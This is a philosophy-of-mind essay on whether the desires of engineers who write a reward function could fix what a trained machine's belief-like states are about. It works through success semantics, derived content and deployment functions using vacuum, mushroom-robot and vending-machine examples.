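# Can the desires of the engineers who write a reward function fix what a machine's beliefs are about?

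## What success semantics says about belief, and what a reward function does

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about how beliefs come to be about things. A belief's content is the condition under which the belief is true. On this theory, that is the condition under which the behaviour the belief causes would satisfy the agent's desires. Reinforcement learning is a way of training machines in which a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually comes to choose the actions that bring in the highest totals. Engineers write the reward function, which is the rule that produces the numbers.

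Machines trained this way can end up with internal states that guide their behaviour much as beliefs would. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a state that usually occurs when its charging dock is to the left and that makes it drive left. We can call such a state "belief-like" without deciding whether it is a belief. Success semantics can support the claim that the state is about the dock only if there are desires for the robot's driving to satisfy, and it is far from obvious that a vacuum cleaner wants anything. The engineers who wrote its reward function did want something, so the question is whether their desires could take the place of the robot's own.

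### Belief and successful action

Success semantics grew out of a remark about chickens in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium by the philosophers Frank Ramsey and G. E. Moore. Ramsey, who wrote the first half, considered a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because eating them has gone badly before. In a thin sense of the word, the chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that its behaviour is tied to poison in particular because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. More generally, any set of actions that is useful exactly when p is the case might count as a belief that p. He offered this tentatively, then turned to beliefs that people put into words, which he thought a better subject for logic. Nanay points out in *Success semantics* (2012) that Ramsey never claimed the suggestion covered every belief.

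The philosopher J. T. Whyte did make that claim, in papers of 1990 and 1991 that turned the remark into a general theory. His principle for belief, which he labelled R after Ramsey, comes to this:

(R) A state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true.

Suppose Mary has a plate of food in front of her, and some state of her brain makes her leave it alone. She wants to eat the food if it is safe and to leave it if it is poisoned. Leaving it gives her what she wants if and only if the food is poisoned, so by principle R the state represents that the food is poisoned. Both parts of the desire matter, because if she only wanted to avoid poison, leaving the plate would give her what she wanted whatever was on it, and her behaviour would not determine that her belief is about poison.

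The principle allows for false beliefs, as any theory of content must. If the food is wholesome, Mary goes hungry needlessly, but she still believes it is poisoned, because the content of her belief depends on what would have made her behaviour succeed. Principle R also doesn't mention neurons. A state of an octopus's ganglia or of a silicon chip could satisfy it equally well, provided that the state combines with desires in the right way. This is why people consider applying the principle to machines.

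People seldom act on a single belief, which complicates success semantics. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of a man who walks to a nearby shop for bread because he believes that it is a bakery, that it is open, that bread costs about three dollars and that he has the money. To handle such cases, Whyte applies principle R to the whole set of beliefs behind an action, then compares sets. The belief that the shop is a bakery also contributes to other actions, such as ringing a friend who works there to ask for a recipe. The success conditions of all these actions share the requirement that the shop is a bakery, and that is the content of the belief. Nanay likens the procedure to solving simultaneous equations.

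A harder problem is that true beliefs do not guarantee success, as Whyte wanted them to. I may be right that the biscuits are in the kitchen cupboard and still fail to get one because someone has locked the cupboard door. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, so the failure comes from a false belief after all. Nanay responds with a dilemma. If the extra belief is one that people need in order to act, it need not guarantee success, since people often try things that they think may fail. If it is simply whatever belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

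Nanay's own remedy is to return to something like Ramsey's modest scope and apply the idea only to the simple states that directly guide movement. Shojaeenejad keeps beliefs within the theory but requires only that their truth raise the probability of success. The title of a later paper, *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018), suggests that these repairs have not persuaded everyone. None of these problems has to do with machines, and someone who rejects success semantics for people has little reason to want it for robots.

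### Why some desires need content from another source

Principle R explains what beliefs are about by appeal to what desires are for, so desires need an account as well. The obvious one mirrors it:

(F) A state is a desire for outcome O if it tends to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

Mary's wish counts as a wish to eat only safe food because, together with her beliefs about which foods are safe, it makes her act in ways that would lead her to eat only safe food if those beliefs were true.

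Together, R and F are circular, because beliefs get their content from desires and desires get theirs from beliefs. Two things can be defined together by the roles they play relative to each other if the description of those roles is rich enough, but here it is too thin. Suppose a man walks to a cupboard and opens it. Both principles hold if we read his two states as a desire for biscuits and a belief that there are biscuits in the cupboard. They hold just as well if we read the states as a desire for matches and a belief that there are matches in the cupboard. His later behaviour doesn't settle which reading is right, because we can accommodate each new action by adjusting the beliefs and desires together. R and F therefore relate truth to fulfilment without explaining what either is.

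Whyte's way out was to find a stock of basic desires whose content does not depend on any belief:

(S) A state is a basic desire for O if O would end the state in a way that makes the agent more likely, when the state is next active, to repeat whatever led to O.

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, illustrates this with a craving for chocolate. Someone goes to the fridge and gets some. The chocolate ends the craving and makes another trip to the fridge more likely the next time the craving comes. Both parts of the principle are needed. Sour milk may well end hunger, but drinking it doesn't make people more likely to drink it again, so hunger is not a desire for sour milk.

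Whyte hoped that principle S would fix the content of some desires, that R would use those desires to fix the content of some beliefs, and that F would use those beliefs to fix the content of the desires S cannot handle. The wish for cremation is one of these, since the person who had it is dead by the time it comes true and cannot repeat any action. Chandler argues that the plan fails at the second step, because applying R to a belief requires the contents of all the desires with which that belief could combine, and S has supplied only some of them. If the belief combines only with desires that S has handled, F has nothing left to explain. Whyte himself saw that S gives odd results in some cases, as when imitation cherries satisfy a desire for real ones. To repair this, Shojaeenejad starts from desires for the agent's own sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste, but this would be of little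 help with a machine that has no sensations.

Even if S fails, success semantics still needs some desires whose content comes from outside the circle of R and F. In the passage that Chandler quotes, Whyte says that if a few desires get their content "in some other way", R and F may be able to supply the content of the rest. He proposed principle S as that other way, but his conditional doesn't rule out a different one.

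### Reward and the update formula

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it that it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent is in a state, which here means a situation in the environment, not a state of mind. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a number called a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

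An agent that considered only the next reward would do badly, because many useful actions bring no immediate reward. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, gives the example of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to drinking. Many learning methods therefore store an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less in this total, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

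The agent improves its estimates by comparing each one with a slightly later and better-informed one. Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's forecast gives 60 per cent, there is no need to wait for Saturday before lowering Monday's figure. In symbols, the error in the old estimate is

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

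where R is the reward just received (and no relation of Whyte's principle R), s′ is the new state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The agent then moves its old estimate some fraction of the way towards removing the error.

The vacuum cleaner is in the hallway with the dock to its left, and its reward function gives −1 for every ordinary step and +10 for docking. Its estimate is 6 for driving left and 6.5 for driving right. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries another, and this time it drives left. It receives −1 and ends up in front of the dock, where its estimate for driving on is 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 2. If the robot corrects half the error each time, its estimate for driving left rises from 6 to 7. That is higher than the estimate for driving right, so the next time the robot is in the hallway it will usually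 go left. If the other figures stay the same, further passes bring the estimate closer to 8, where the error is zero.

This calculation doesn't include the engineers' aim, meaning the outcome they wanted when they wrote the reward. One engineer might subtract a point per step to spare the battery, and another to keep the robot out from under people's feet. Both write −1, so in either case the error is 2, the new estimate is 7, and the robot goes left. The aim influences which number the engineers attach to which event, but after that the learning process receives only the number.

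Practitioners do refer to the designer's aim when they describe their work. According to Haas, the researcher designs the reward to communicate what she wants the artificial agent to achieve. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise that a goal should specify "what we want to achieve", where "we" refers to the designers, and leave out how to achieve it. They also place the computation of reward in the environment, because the agent cannot alter it at will. Haas notes that animals are a harder case, because no outside party awards points to a young plover for finding food, and researchers still disagree about where its rewards come from.

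Principle S covers the robot only if certain outcomes make its behaviour more likely and the robot also has a state that drives the behaviour and goes away once the outcome arrives. The formula establishes only the first condition, because no term in it stands for such a state. A particular machine might contain one, but showing that it did would take further argument.

### Original and derived content

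Philosophers call the aboutness of beliefs, words and pictures intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a map of South Bend, Indiana. Its black lines are about the city's streets, and a curving blue stripe is about the St. Joseph River. The stripe also has an accuracy condition, since it is wrong if the river bends the other way. The ink stands for water only because people drew the map, and others read it, with certain intentions and conventions in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats pictures, signposts and words as things whose aboutness seems to come from the minds that produce them.

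Content of this sort is derived, which means that a thing has it only because other agents intend, use or interpret the thing in a certain way. A state has original content if it doesn't get that content from anyone else's mental states. The usual view is that human thoughts have original content, while maps and sentences have derived content. Success semantics is one attempt to explain how thoughts get original content. If Whyte's version worked, people's beliefs would have original content, because the desires it relies on are the believer's own.

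The contrast is harder to apply to machines. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, begin with a printed encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a tool that people designed for their own use. They then imagine a computer that stores the same text and answers typed questions. On the usual view, this machine is still a tool and its answers mean what they mean because of us, even if a naive user might think there was somebody inside. The same goes for a chess program. Some of its internal states represent the position on the board, and it has the goal of winning, but both the representation and the goal appear to derive from its makers.

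Dennett and Haugeland describe this line of thought as a persuasive theme but not really an argument. Dennett has gone further elsewhere, and *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four separate claims in one of his essays, including that humans have only derived content and that there is no distinction to draw. These two claims are very different, and the paper contends that the essay establishes neither for the contents of thoughts.

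### The question, and four answers to it

The claim that machines lack desires is open to dispute. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire allow both to language agents, which use a language model to plan and act and keep their plans in plain English. It grants that a theory that ties belief and desire to the detailed workings of human cognition might exclude them. The case for desires seems weaker for a vacuum cleaner with a table of estimates. Principle R needs desires, so the question here is whether the engineers' desires could serve if a machine has none of its own.

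According to the designer-desire thesis, the engineers' desires could fix what a machine's beliefs are about. On this view, the robot's state is about the dock because the state causes driving that would give the engineers what they wanted if the dock were to the left.

Some philosophers hold that designers and users fix what a machine's states represent, much as they fix what a map represents. Others reply that content derived in this way, even if it is real, is not the content of a belief. A third group holds that a machine gains content of its own through learning, because training keeps some internal states because of what they do. Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is best understood by ascribing them. They reject the distinction between original and derived content, on which the other three positions depend.

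## How the engineers' desires could take the place of the machine's own

Whyte's principle R explains what a belief is about by appeal to the believer's own desires. The designer-desire thesis keeps the principle and puts the engineers' desire where the believer's would be:

(D) A state B of a machine means that P if B tends to cause behaviour that would fulfil the engineers' desire if P were true.

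This wording is a reconstruction that combines principle R with the way reinforcement learning researchers talk about goals, not a quotation from someone who defends the view.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the claim that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising total reward. They first assume that whoever pursues a goal also holds the preferences behind it. They then turn to a case that they say often arises in practice, in which a designer has a goal in mind for a separate learning agent. The designer makes her own observations, which may include things the agent never observes, and sends the agent a signal that reflects her preferences. Bowling and colleagues don't discuss beliefs, so D goes well beyond their claims. But their designer has preferences about outcomes, which are the kind of thing principle R needs.

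We should read the last clause of D strictly, to mean that the behaviour would fulfil the desire if, and only if, P is the case. Otherwise "edible and grown under an oak" would also fit the formula, because picking a mushroom that is edible and grew under an oak would fulfil a desire for edible mushrooms. Ramsey avoided this problem by asking when an action is useful "if, and only if" something is the case.

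### A robot that picks mushrooms

Suppose engineers build a robot to gather wild mushrooms. They want it to pick the edible ones and leave the rest. Nobody has time to identify every mushroom by hand, so a scanner checks each item the robot picks, and the reward function gives +1 if the item passes and −1 if it fails.

The training set contains 1,000 items. The scanner passes all 700 edible ones and rejects all 300 inedible ones. Training leaves the robot with an internal state, B, that makes it pick whatever is in front of its camera. When the engineers run the robot through the training set, B occurs on 690 of the edible items and 10 of the inedible ones. Then they send the robot into a wood, where it meets 50 inedible lookalikes of a kind missing from the training set. All 50 trigger B, so the robot picks them, and the scanner passes them.

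Leaving aside everything else the robot picks in the wood, B has now occurred 750 times. If B is a belief at all, the number of times it was false depends on what B means.

| What B might mean | False in training | False in use | Total false |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is edible | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| This will pass the scanner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| This has the look that triggers B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits the ten edible items that the robot left behind, because B did not occur in those cases and so there was no belief that could be false.

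The third meaning makes error impossible. B occurs when an item has the look that triggers B, so the robot would be right whatever it picked. A theory of belief has to allow for mistakes, so the lack of errors is no reason to choose this meaning.

We can't use the training data to choose between the other two. Every edible item in the set passes the scanner and every inedible item fails, so B matches edibility exactly as well as it matches passing. Replacing the scanner with a perfect detector of edibility would have produced the same rewards.

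The robot's behaviour doesn't settle what B means either, because the robot picks the lookalikes on both readings. They pass the scanner but are not edible, so picking them is a mistake if B means "edible" and correct if B means "will pass the scanner".

A desire can settle what B means. The engineers want edible items picked and inedible ones left, so picking an item gives them what they want exactly when the item is edible. By D, then, B means "edible", and the robot has had 60 false beliefs. If the scanner's manufacturer had built the same robot to collect items that would pass the scanner at a trade fair, picking an item would give the manufacturer what it wanted exactly when the item would pass. B would then mean "will pass the scanner", and only 10 of the beliefs would be false, even though the two robots might run the same code and make the same movements.

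Many theories allow content to depend on things outside the believer, so two identical machines could differ in what their states mean, though some readers will find this odd. Shojaeenejad calls such content broad content and offers success semantics as a theory of it. D is unusual because it includes other people's desires among the outside things.

### Imitation cherries and normal conditions

The best argument for D comes from a difficulty Whyte met in explaining human desires. According to his principle S, a basic desire is for the outcome that both ends it and encourages the person to act the same way next time. Suppose someone wants to eat cherries but can't tell them from imitations that taste the same. Imitations from a stall end her craving, and she goes back there the next time she has it. S then implies that she wanted either cherries or imitations, although she may have wanted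 only real cherries.

Shojaeenejad describes a similar case involving money. A man who wants to be richer sends his savings to a fraudulent investment service. The rising figures on his screen quiet his desire for a while and make him more likely to send more, but the firm keeps the money. Principle S can also fail in the opposite direction. If someone forced cherries into the mouth of a person who wanted to eat them and worked her jaws, she would get what she wanted, but she would have done nothing she could become more likely to repeat.

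Whyte responded by restricting S to normal conditions, which he then had to define. He could not define them as the conditions in which an outcome reinforces behaviour exactly when it fulfils the desire, because fulfilment was what he wanted to explain. He also could not define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be common. In a town where every stall sold imitations, people who wanted real cherries would be wrong most of the time but would still want real cherries.

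He decided that an outcome is what someone desires if it would go on satisfying her however much her perception improved. Someone with a finer palate would reject the imitations, so they would no longer count. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious than she suggests, since an improvement might simply be a greater ability to tell things apart, but he agrees that there is a problem. The ability to tell cherries from imitations is relevant to a desire for cherries, while the ability to tell microscopic events apart is not, and it's hard to explain why without mentioning that the desire is for cherries. A finer palate might also change what the person wants, so that only certain kinds of cherry would do.

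The mushroom robot is in much the same position as the person at the stall. A lookalike earns +1 just as an edible mushroom does, so we cannot tell from reinforcement which of them the robot is after. But its makers built it to gather edible mushrooms, so conditions are normal for it when the scanner passes only edible items.

The same purpose determines what counts as an improvement. A camera that could distinguish the lookalikes from edible mushrooms would be an improvement, but one that recorded the exact shade of the moss beside them would not, unless the shade helped with the first task. As Hattiangadi said, we have to assume that someone wants something. This isn't circular here, because the desire is the engineers', and we can say what they want without mentioning any state of the robot. B's meaning also doesn't depend on what is usual. If lookalikes took over the wood, B would still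 mean "edible" and would nearly always be false.

D also avoids Chandler's objection that R requires us to know the contents of all the desires a belief could combine with. If only the engineers' desire for edible mushrooms counts, we already know the one content we need. Whyte could not limit himself to one desire, because he also wanted to explain desires such as the wish for cremation. D is only about the robot's belief-like states, so its defender has no further desires to explain.

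Whyte hoped to explain mental content without assuming any, but D assumes the content of the engineers' desires, which then needs a separate explanation. The argument also shows only that the engineers' purpose could settle what B means. Whether it does depends on how well that purpose fits the role R gives to desire.

### A desire outside the machine

Under principle R, a desire and a belief together cause behaviour. If Mary stopped caring about poison, her belief that the food is poisoned would no longer keep her from eating.

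The engineers' desire is not a cause inside the robot in this way. It led them to write a reward function, and training with that function produced a robot that picks an item whenever B occurs. All of this happened before the robot entered the wood, so it would go on picking mushrooms even if the engineers had since lost interest in them or died.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives the example of a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do, with changes in the score as its reward. Estimates of future reward, like the vacuum cleaner's, cause the program's behaviour, because it chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the mushroom robot works like this, its estimates come closest to playing the role of desire in R, because they combine with the robot's current state to produce an action. But they are estimates of reward, and the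 scanner determines when the robot gets any.

*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates two things people might mean by an agent's goal. One is the state of the world its actions aim to achieve, which for a reinforcement learning agent is whatever its learned policy leads it to pursue. The other is a measure the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. The mushroom robot may have goals in both senses, but the engineers' desire for edible mushrooms is neither its learned policy nor its measure of value.

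A defender of D could reply that a desire need not be present when the robot acts. Butlin describes a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske in which a state's history matters. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets has a visual state that correlates with them, and learning connected this state to pecking partly because of that correlation. The engineers' desire could also be part of the robot's history, since training connected B to picking partly because the engineers wanted edible mushrooms. If they had wanted to clear the wood of inedible ones, they would have reversed the rewards, and the robot would presumably have learned to leave the items it now picks.

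This reply gives the desire a causal role, but it changes the theory. In the version of Ramsey's idea that González de Prado Salas takes from Dokic and Engel, true beliefs lead to success "whatever the underlying motivating desires". If I believe there is water in my flask, I may drink it or pour it on a plant, depending on what I want. B only makes the robot pick things, and doesn't combine with different desires to produce different actions.

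We might therefore apply D only to simpler states than beliefs, as Nanay does with success semantics in general. He calls the states that directly guide movement pragmatic representations, and he uses an experiment with distorting goggles to show that they aren't beliefs. The goggles shift everything the wearer sees to one side. If she throws a ball at a basket, she will miss, even if she knows about the shift and has a true belief about where the basket is, because the state guiding her arm misrepresents the basket's position. B seems more like that state than like her belief. But the thrower is trying to get what she herself wants, so restricting D to simpler states makes B fit the theory better without explaining why someone else's desire should count.

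Ramsey's original wording offers another way to avoid the objection about causes. In the passage about the chicken, he spoke of actions being useful and did not mention the chicken's desires. An action can be useful to someone whose desires did not help cause it. We could then say that B means "edible" because picking an item is useful exactly when the item is edible.

But we would have to say who the action is useful to. Avoiding a caterpillar is useful to the chicken only if the caterpillar is poisonous, but it is always useful to the caterpillar. Ramsey could leave this out because the chicken is obviously the one that matters. The robot gains nothing from mushrooms, so we have to choose whose benefit counts, and we still need a reason to choose the engineers'.

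The engineers could also try to put their desire into the machine. *AI Wellbeing* explains that, for representationalists, to desire something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. Suppose a language agent controlled the robot and consulted a written instruction to gather edible mushrooms whenever it made a plan. The instruction would combine with the agent's other states to cause picking, much as R requires. But on the representationalist view, the agent might then have a desire of its own, and we would not need to appeal to the engineers' desire.

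We could instead look for evidence of the engineers' desire in what the robot does. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) treats an agent's desires as hypotheses that human observers form about its behaviour and then test. In the cooking game Overcooked, one hypothesis is that an agent desires to start cooking when the pot is empty. According to the paper, when an agent shows such a desire, the cause is often a feature of its design, such as the reward function. The engineers' desire would then have an effect that we could observe. But on the training set, testing the hypothesis that the mushroom robot desires edible items would give the same results as testing the hypothesis that it desires items that pass, so we would still have to ask the engineers what they wanted.

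### Which desire counts

The engineers want many things besides edible mushrooms, including pay and publications. If all their desires counted, each could add something to what B means. For example, they want the robot not to break its arm or take mushrooms from private land, so B would have to mean that the item is edible, light enough to lift and on public land. Chandler's point about R applies here too, because the list of desires that might be relevant has no obvious end.

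Some of these desires make no difference. An engineer on a fixed salary gets paid whatever the robot picks, so her desire for pay doesn't favour one meaning of B over another. Suppose she also wants to publish a paper, and a journal will accept it if at least 95 per cent of the robot's picks in training are edible. Of the 700 picks, 690 were edible, or about 98.6 per cent, so one more mistake would not have changed the decision.

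Some of the engineer's other desires would give B a different meaning. If she earns a bonus for every item that passes the scanner, picking an item gets her the bonus exactly when the item will pass. Her desire for money would then make B mean "will pass the scanner", while her desire for edible mushrooms would make it mean "edible". D needs a rule for choosing which desire fixes the meaning.

The work of Bowling and colleagues suggests counting only the preference that the reward reflects. They prove that if someone's preferences between courses of events meet five conditions, then some reward function, together with a rule for discounting later rewards, ranks those courses of events in the same order. One condition is that the preferences never run in a circle. Another, which Bowling and colleagues add to the standard list, concerns what happens when the same event comes before each of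 two courses of events. It must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event. In symbols,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is a course of events, t is an event placed before it, u is the value of the whole, r(t) is the reward for t and γ(t) is the factor, which lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 throughout, the value of a day in the wood is just the number of picked items that pass minus the number that fail.

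This rule leaves out the engineer's salary and her publications, but it also leaves out edible mushrooms, because the reward function depends only on the scanner's verdict. From the rewards, we can infer only a preference for items that pass. B would then mean "will pass the scanner", and we could have learned this from the reward function without asking what anyone wanted.

A defender of D therefore has to appeal to the engineers' aim, which may differ from what the machine is rewarded for. The engineers used the scanner because they wanted edible mushrooms, but they wanted edible mushrooms to keep customers healthy, and healthy customers to make sales. Each of these aims would give B a different meaning, because an edible mushroom may still make an allergic customer ill, and a good one may not sell.

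Perhaps we should stop at the outcome by which the engineers would judge whether the robot had made a mistake. They would blame the robot for picking a poisonous lookalike but not for a fall in the price of mushrooms. This rule seems sensible, and it gives B the meaning "edible". But it also makes B's content depend on what the engineers think the robot is for, so a desire alone is no longer enough to fix it.

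The rule works less well when the engineers disagree. One may want every edible species while another wants only those that shops will buy. Voting may not help, since a group of three can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. No reward function could represent circular preferences like these. A written specification would resolve the disagreement if the team had agreed on one.

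Desires also change over time. Suppose a museum buys the robot to collect poisonous lookalikes for an exhibition, and sends it to a part of the wood where nothing else triggers B. If current desires determine what B means, B now means something like "poisonous lookalike", although nothing in the robot has changed. If the engineers' desires when they wrote the reward determine it, B still means "edible". The robot could then bring back 50 specimens that the museum wanted and have had a false belief about every one.

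## The view that designers and users fix what a machine's states represent

Many people would say that the museum gave the robot a new job and that B's meaning changed with it. They think a machine's states have derived content, like the lines on a map. People make and use machines for their own purposes, and on this view what the machine's states represent depends on those purposes.

We can call such a purpose an assigned function, meaning what a thing is for because someone made it or uses it for that. Assigned functions are close to desires but not the same. A patient who types her symptoms into a diagnostic program may hope to read that she is healthy, but she is using the program to find out whether she is. If the screen shows "healthy" when she is ill, the result is a mistake even though she hoped for it. Assigned functions also help with the problem of which desires count. The engineers'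 desire for their salaries doesn't count, because the mushroom robot isn't for paying them.

### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's example is an American soft-drink machine with a device for checking coins. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device sometimes makes mistakes. A slug, a worthless metal disc, also produces Q if it is similar enough to a quarter, and the device occasionally rejects a genuine quarter.

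The mechanism alone doesn't make these events mistakes. The laws of physics ensure that a good slug puts the machine in state Q as reliably as a quarter does, so from the device alone we could call it a quarter-detector, a slug-detector or a detector of both. According to Dennett, it is a quarter-detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users all intend it to detect quarters. They may know that some slugs will get through and do nothing about it, because a better device would cost more than the stolen drinks. Accepting one of those slugs is still an error, because the machine is for selling drinks to people who put in quarters.

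Now someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as U.S. quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell those dated 1966 to 1984 from quarters, although anyone who looks at the design can. Suppose the first 100 coins the device accepts there are 95 quarter-balboas, 4 U.S. quarters and 1 slug. If Q still means "U.S. quarter", the device has been wrong 96 times. If Q now means "quarter-balboa", it has been wrong 5 times, about the four U.S. quarters and the slug.

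The journey changes nothing inside the device. Dennett imagines adding a counter that has kept a running total over ten years of service, but it's hard to see how that total could settle what Q means in Panama. He thinks the answer depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but its later acceptances mean "quarter-balboa" once the people who could put it to work notice that it is useful. Dennett uses the example to argue that human thoughts get their content in no deeper way, but we can accept what he says about the device without accepting that conclusion.

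*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a thermostat, which contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The strip has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there for that purpose, and it represents the temperature for us. A spare strip of the same metals lying in a drawer would bend in the same way without representing anything. If we used the thermostat for some other purpose, the strip would seem to lose its function.

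Principle D and this view give the same result for the vending machine in the United States. Its makers want it to release a drink exactly when a customer has put in a quarter, so Q means "U.S. quarter". In Panama they give different results. If only the original engineers' desires count, Q still means "U.S. quarter" and the device is wrong 96 times out of 100, even though the people who run it would have almost no complaints.

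### Parts that nobody designed

The coin-checking device is an easy case because an engineer put it into the machine and knew what it would do. With a trained network, by contrast, engineers choose the general layout and the reward function, and training then adjusts a very large number of internal settings. Training produced the mushroom robot's state B in this way. Nobody decided that the robot should have it, and the engineers may not know that it exists.

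The philosopher C. Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of opaque networks do not get functions from anyone's intentions. A network is opaque if the people who build it don't understand how its parts work. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a reply to Hurshman, the argument is that engineers lack the beliefs they would need to form such intentions. A watchmaker can intend a spring to drive the hands because she has beliefs about the spring and what it will do, but an engineer who doesn't know that a part of the network exists can't intend it to detect edible mushrooms.

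Under this argument, the robot as a whole still has an assigned function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems have functions at least to the same degree as other human artefacts, because people make so many choices in designing and building them. The mushroom robot is for gathering edible mushrooms whether or not anyone has looked inside it. But Hurshman argues that this purpose doesn't determine what the robot's internal states represent.

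Principle D avoids the difficulty for B, since it refers to what the engineers want the robot to do and requires no beliefs about B. B makes the robot pick things, so we can ask when picking would give the engineers what they want. But most parts of a network don't produce behaviour by themselves. A state that responds to the shape of a mushroom's gills, for instance, might affect what the robot does only in combination with hundreds of others. To apply Principle D to these parts, we would need some way to work out what each one contributes.

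### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* offers a way to get from the purpose of the whole to the purpose of a part. It is the abstract of a talk by Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, listed in the conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). "Etiological" functions come from a thing's history, and "metasemantics" is the study of what gives states their meaning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that the functions of a network's parts come from its training. Williams wants to do without that view.

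He calls his alternative a deployment function, and defines it first for whole systems:

(W) An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.

A company might deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions. The chatbot then has the function of answering factual questions, even if the training only ever rewarded it for predicting the next word of a text. Williams then defines deployment functions for components:

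(C) A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

He agrees with the theories he opposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Roughly, a state carries information about a condition if its occurrence makes the condition more likely. In the mushroom robot's training set, 70 per cent of the items were edible, but nearly 99 per cent of those that triggered B were. B therefore carries information about edibility, which helps the robot gather edible mushrooms because it picks an item when B occurs. By W and C, B has the function of carrying that information, so it represents that the item is edible.

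Williams's reply to Hurshman uses an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have had any beliefs about this process. Williams argues that the minerals still had the function of forming these plates, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. The Romans' intention concerned only the concrete as a whole, and the chemistry determined which parts served that intention and how.

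He sets three requirements for any account of the functions that give AI systems their content. The first is normativity, which means that the account must distinguish a part that does its job badly from a part that is doing something else. Philosophers sometimes use "function" for any causal role a part plays in a larger system. In that sense, a coin-checking device that accepts slugs has a function in a thief's scheme for getting free drinks, and it has not failed at anything. A deployment function supplies a standard, because the machine is there to sell drinks for quarters and the device has failed to help it do so.

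An account must also allow for misrepresentation. B has the function of carrying information about edibility. When B occurs in front of an inedible lookalike, it fails to perform that function, and the robot picks something nobody wanted it to pick. Williams grants that functions derived from training can meet both requirements.

Williams's argument for preferring deployment functions depends on a third requirement, explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers study what the parts of trained networks do and what they represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes one of these parts represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It also discusses the criticism that one technique, iterative null space projection, fails to separate the content researchers have in mind from other contents easily confused with it. Williams points out that researchers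 ask about content for practical reasons, such as predicting how a model will fail or making it serve people better. They want to know how the model's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now, and those contributions may differ from the roles that training gave the parts.

A thought experiment gives Williams's argument some support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary being with the same internal organisation as a person but none of the history. Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce a network identical to the one in the mushroom robot. None of its states would have a function that came from training, because it was never trained. The engineers could still install it in a robot and send it to pick mushrooms. They would explain the robot's successes and mistakes in the same way as before, and on Williams's account they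 would be right to, because the network's parts would have deployment functions as soon as someone put it to work.

### How far the concrete analogy goes

The analogy is better than Williams makes explicit, because the Romans may not have put the plates into the concrete, just as the engineers did not put B into the robot. The title of the geological paper he cites attributes the minerals to low-temperature reactions between water and rock.

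But C may have little to do with why we are willing to say that the minerals had a function. Suppose Roman builders kept to the recipe because harbour walls made from it lasted. The minerals would then be part of the reason the recipe survived. Williams's opponents appeal to this kind of history, so the example would suit their theory as well as his.

To separate the two, we need a part that helps now but has not helped before. Imagine that a branch scratches the robot's camera lens on its first morning in the wood. The scratch happens to blur some of the lookalikes, so B no longer occurs when the robot sees them, and the robot brings back fewer inedible mushrooms. If a damaged lens counts as a component, it now contributes to the robot's deployment function by blurring lookalikes, so by C it has the function of blurring them. Most of us would call this a lucky accident. If the engineers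 noticed the effect and decided to keep the lens, it would sound more natural to say that the scratch was now for blurring lookalikes, but then the engineers would have a belief about the component, as Hurshman requires.

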